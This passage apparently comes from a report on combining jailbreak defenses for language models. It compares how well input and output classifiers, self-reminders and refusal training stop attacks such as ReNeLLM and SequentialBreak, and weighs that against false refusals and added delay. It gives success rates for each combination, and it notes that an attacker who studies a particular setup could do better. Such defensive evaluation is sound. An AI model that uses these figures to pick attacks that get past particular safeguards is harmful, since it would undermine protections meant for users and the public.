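The four classifiers together did about as well against ReNeLLM as they would if they failed independently, but against SequentialBreak on Vicuna, the output classifiers added nothing to the input classifiers. The rates expected from independent failures are only a rough guide, because each request could succeed on any of several attempts. Since the overlap between classifiers differed between these two attacks, an operator would have to test a combination of defenses on many-shot attacks to know whether they complement or duplicate each other there.

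Combined prompt changes are even less predictable, because they produce one new prompt instead of two separate checks. One attack, which joined a fixed template to an optimized string, succeeded on every request against undefended GPT-3.5. It succeeded on 96% of requests with the self-reminder alone and 99% with ten refusal examples alone. With both defenses, it succeeded on 78% when the reminder was applied first and 22% when it was applied last. Against Vicuna with both defenses, it succeeded on at least 99% of requests in either order.

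Luo and Han tested their three recommended combinations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The full set of input classifiers, self-reminder and three output classifiers reduced attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini. It also rejected 7.6% and 8.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest, while the researchers counted no rejections without the defenses. Using only Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, both on the input, rejected 1.2% of the harmless questions and reduced attack success by 90.4% and 84.8%.

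These combinations might be less practical for long prompts because all three include Prompt Guard 2, which often flagged harmless documents in Liu and colleagues' tests. Luo and Han also chose their attacks by how well the attacks worked on undefended models, so an attacker who studied a particular combination could do better. Cunningham and colleagues provide stronger evidence about human attackers, who spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break Anthropic's 2026 system. No attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. This result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much each defense contributed.

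### When one defense is enough

A developer that publishes its model's weights mostly has to choose between training the model to resist the attack and leaving it undefended. A business that uses someone else's API usually has to choose between changing its prompts and adding a classifier. A company that controls the whole system can use any of these defenses and decide how many are worth combining.

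Developers can respond to a new attack faster by changing a warning or retraining a classifier than by retraining and retesting the main model. Either change can therefore serve as a temporary fix until the next version of the model is ready.

Developers who handle many requests have more reason to train the model than to run separate classifiers, which can add a lot of compute and delay when combined. Luo and Han's full set of classifiers has 43.1 billion parameters in total and added an average of 2.16 seconds per answer in their test. The two classifiers that check only the input have 7.1 billion parameters in total and added no measurable delay.

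Some services can tolerate more refusals than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks while the company works to reduce its classifiers' false alarms. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi reports that an earlier model's safety classifiers triggered on 5% of the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42%, with little change in measured resistance to attack. A security company whose legitimate work often resembles an attack might find the 42% rate unusable and prefer a warning, or a model trained to make finer distinctions.

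Developers can justify more refusals when the possible harm is severe. Anthropic applies broader biological safeguards to Opus 5.5 than to the less capable Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, even though the broader safeguards also restrict legitimate research.

A rough calculation shows when a second defense is worth adding. The invented service described earlier receives 100 attacks among a million prompts. If it already uses the warning that leaves 10% of attacks successful, and the two defenses fail independently, adding the training prevents about 7.5 more successful attacks. If the training also makes the model refuse another 1% of harmless prompts, it causes about 10,000 needless refusals, or roughly 1,300 for each attack prevented. Most operators would accept that trade only to prevent the most severe harms. If every attack that gets past the warning also gets past the training, the training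 prevents no additional attacks and the extra refusals bring no benefit.
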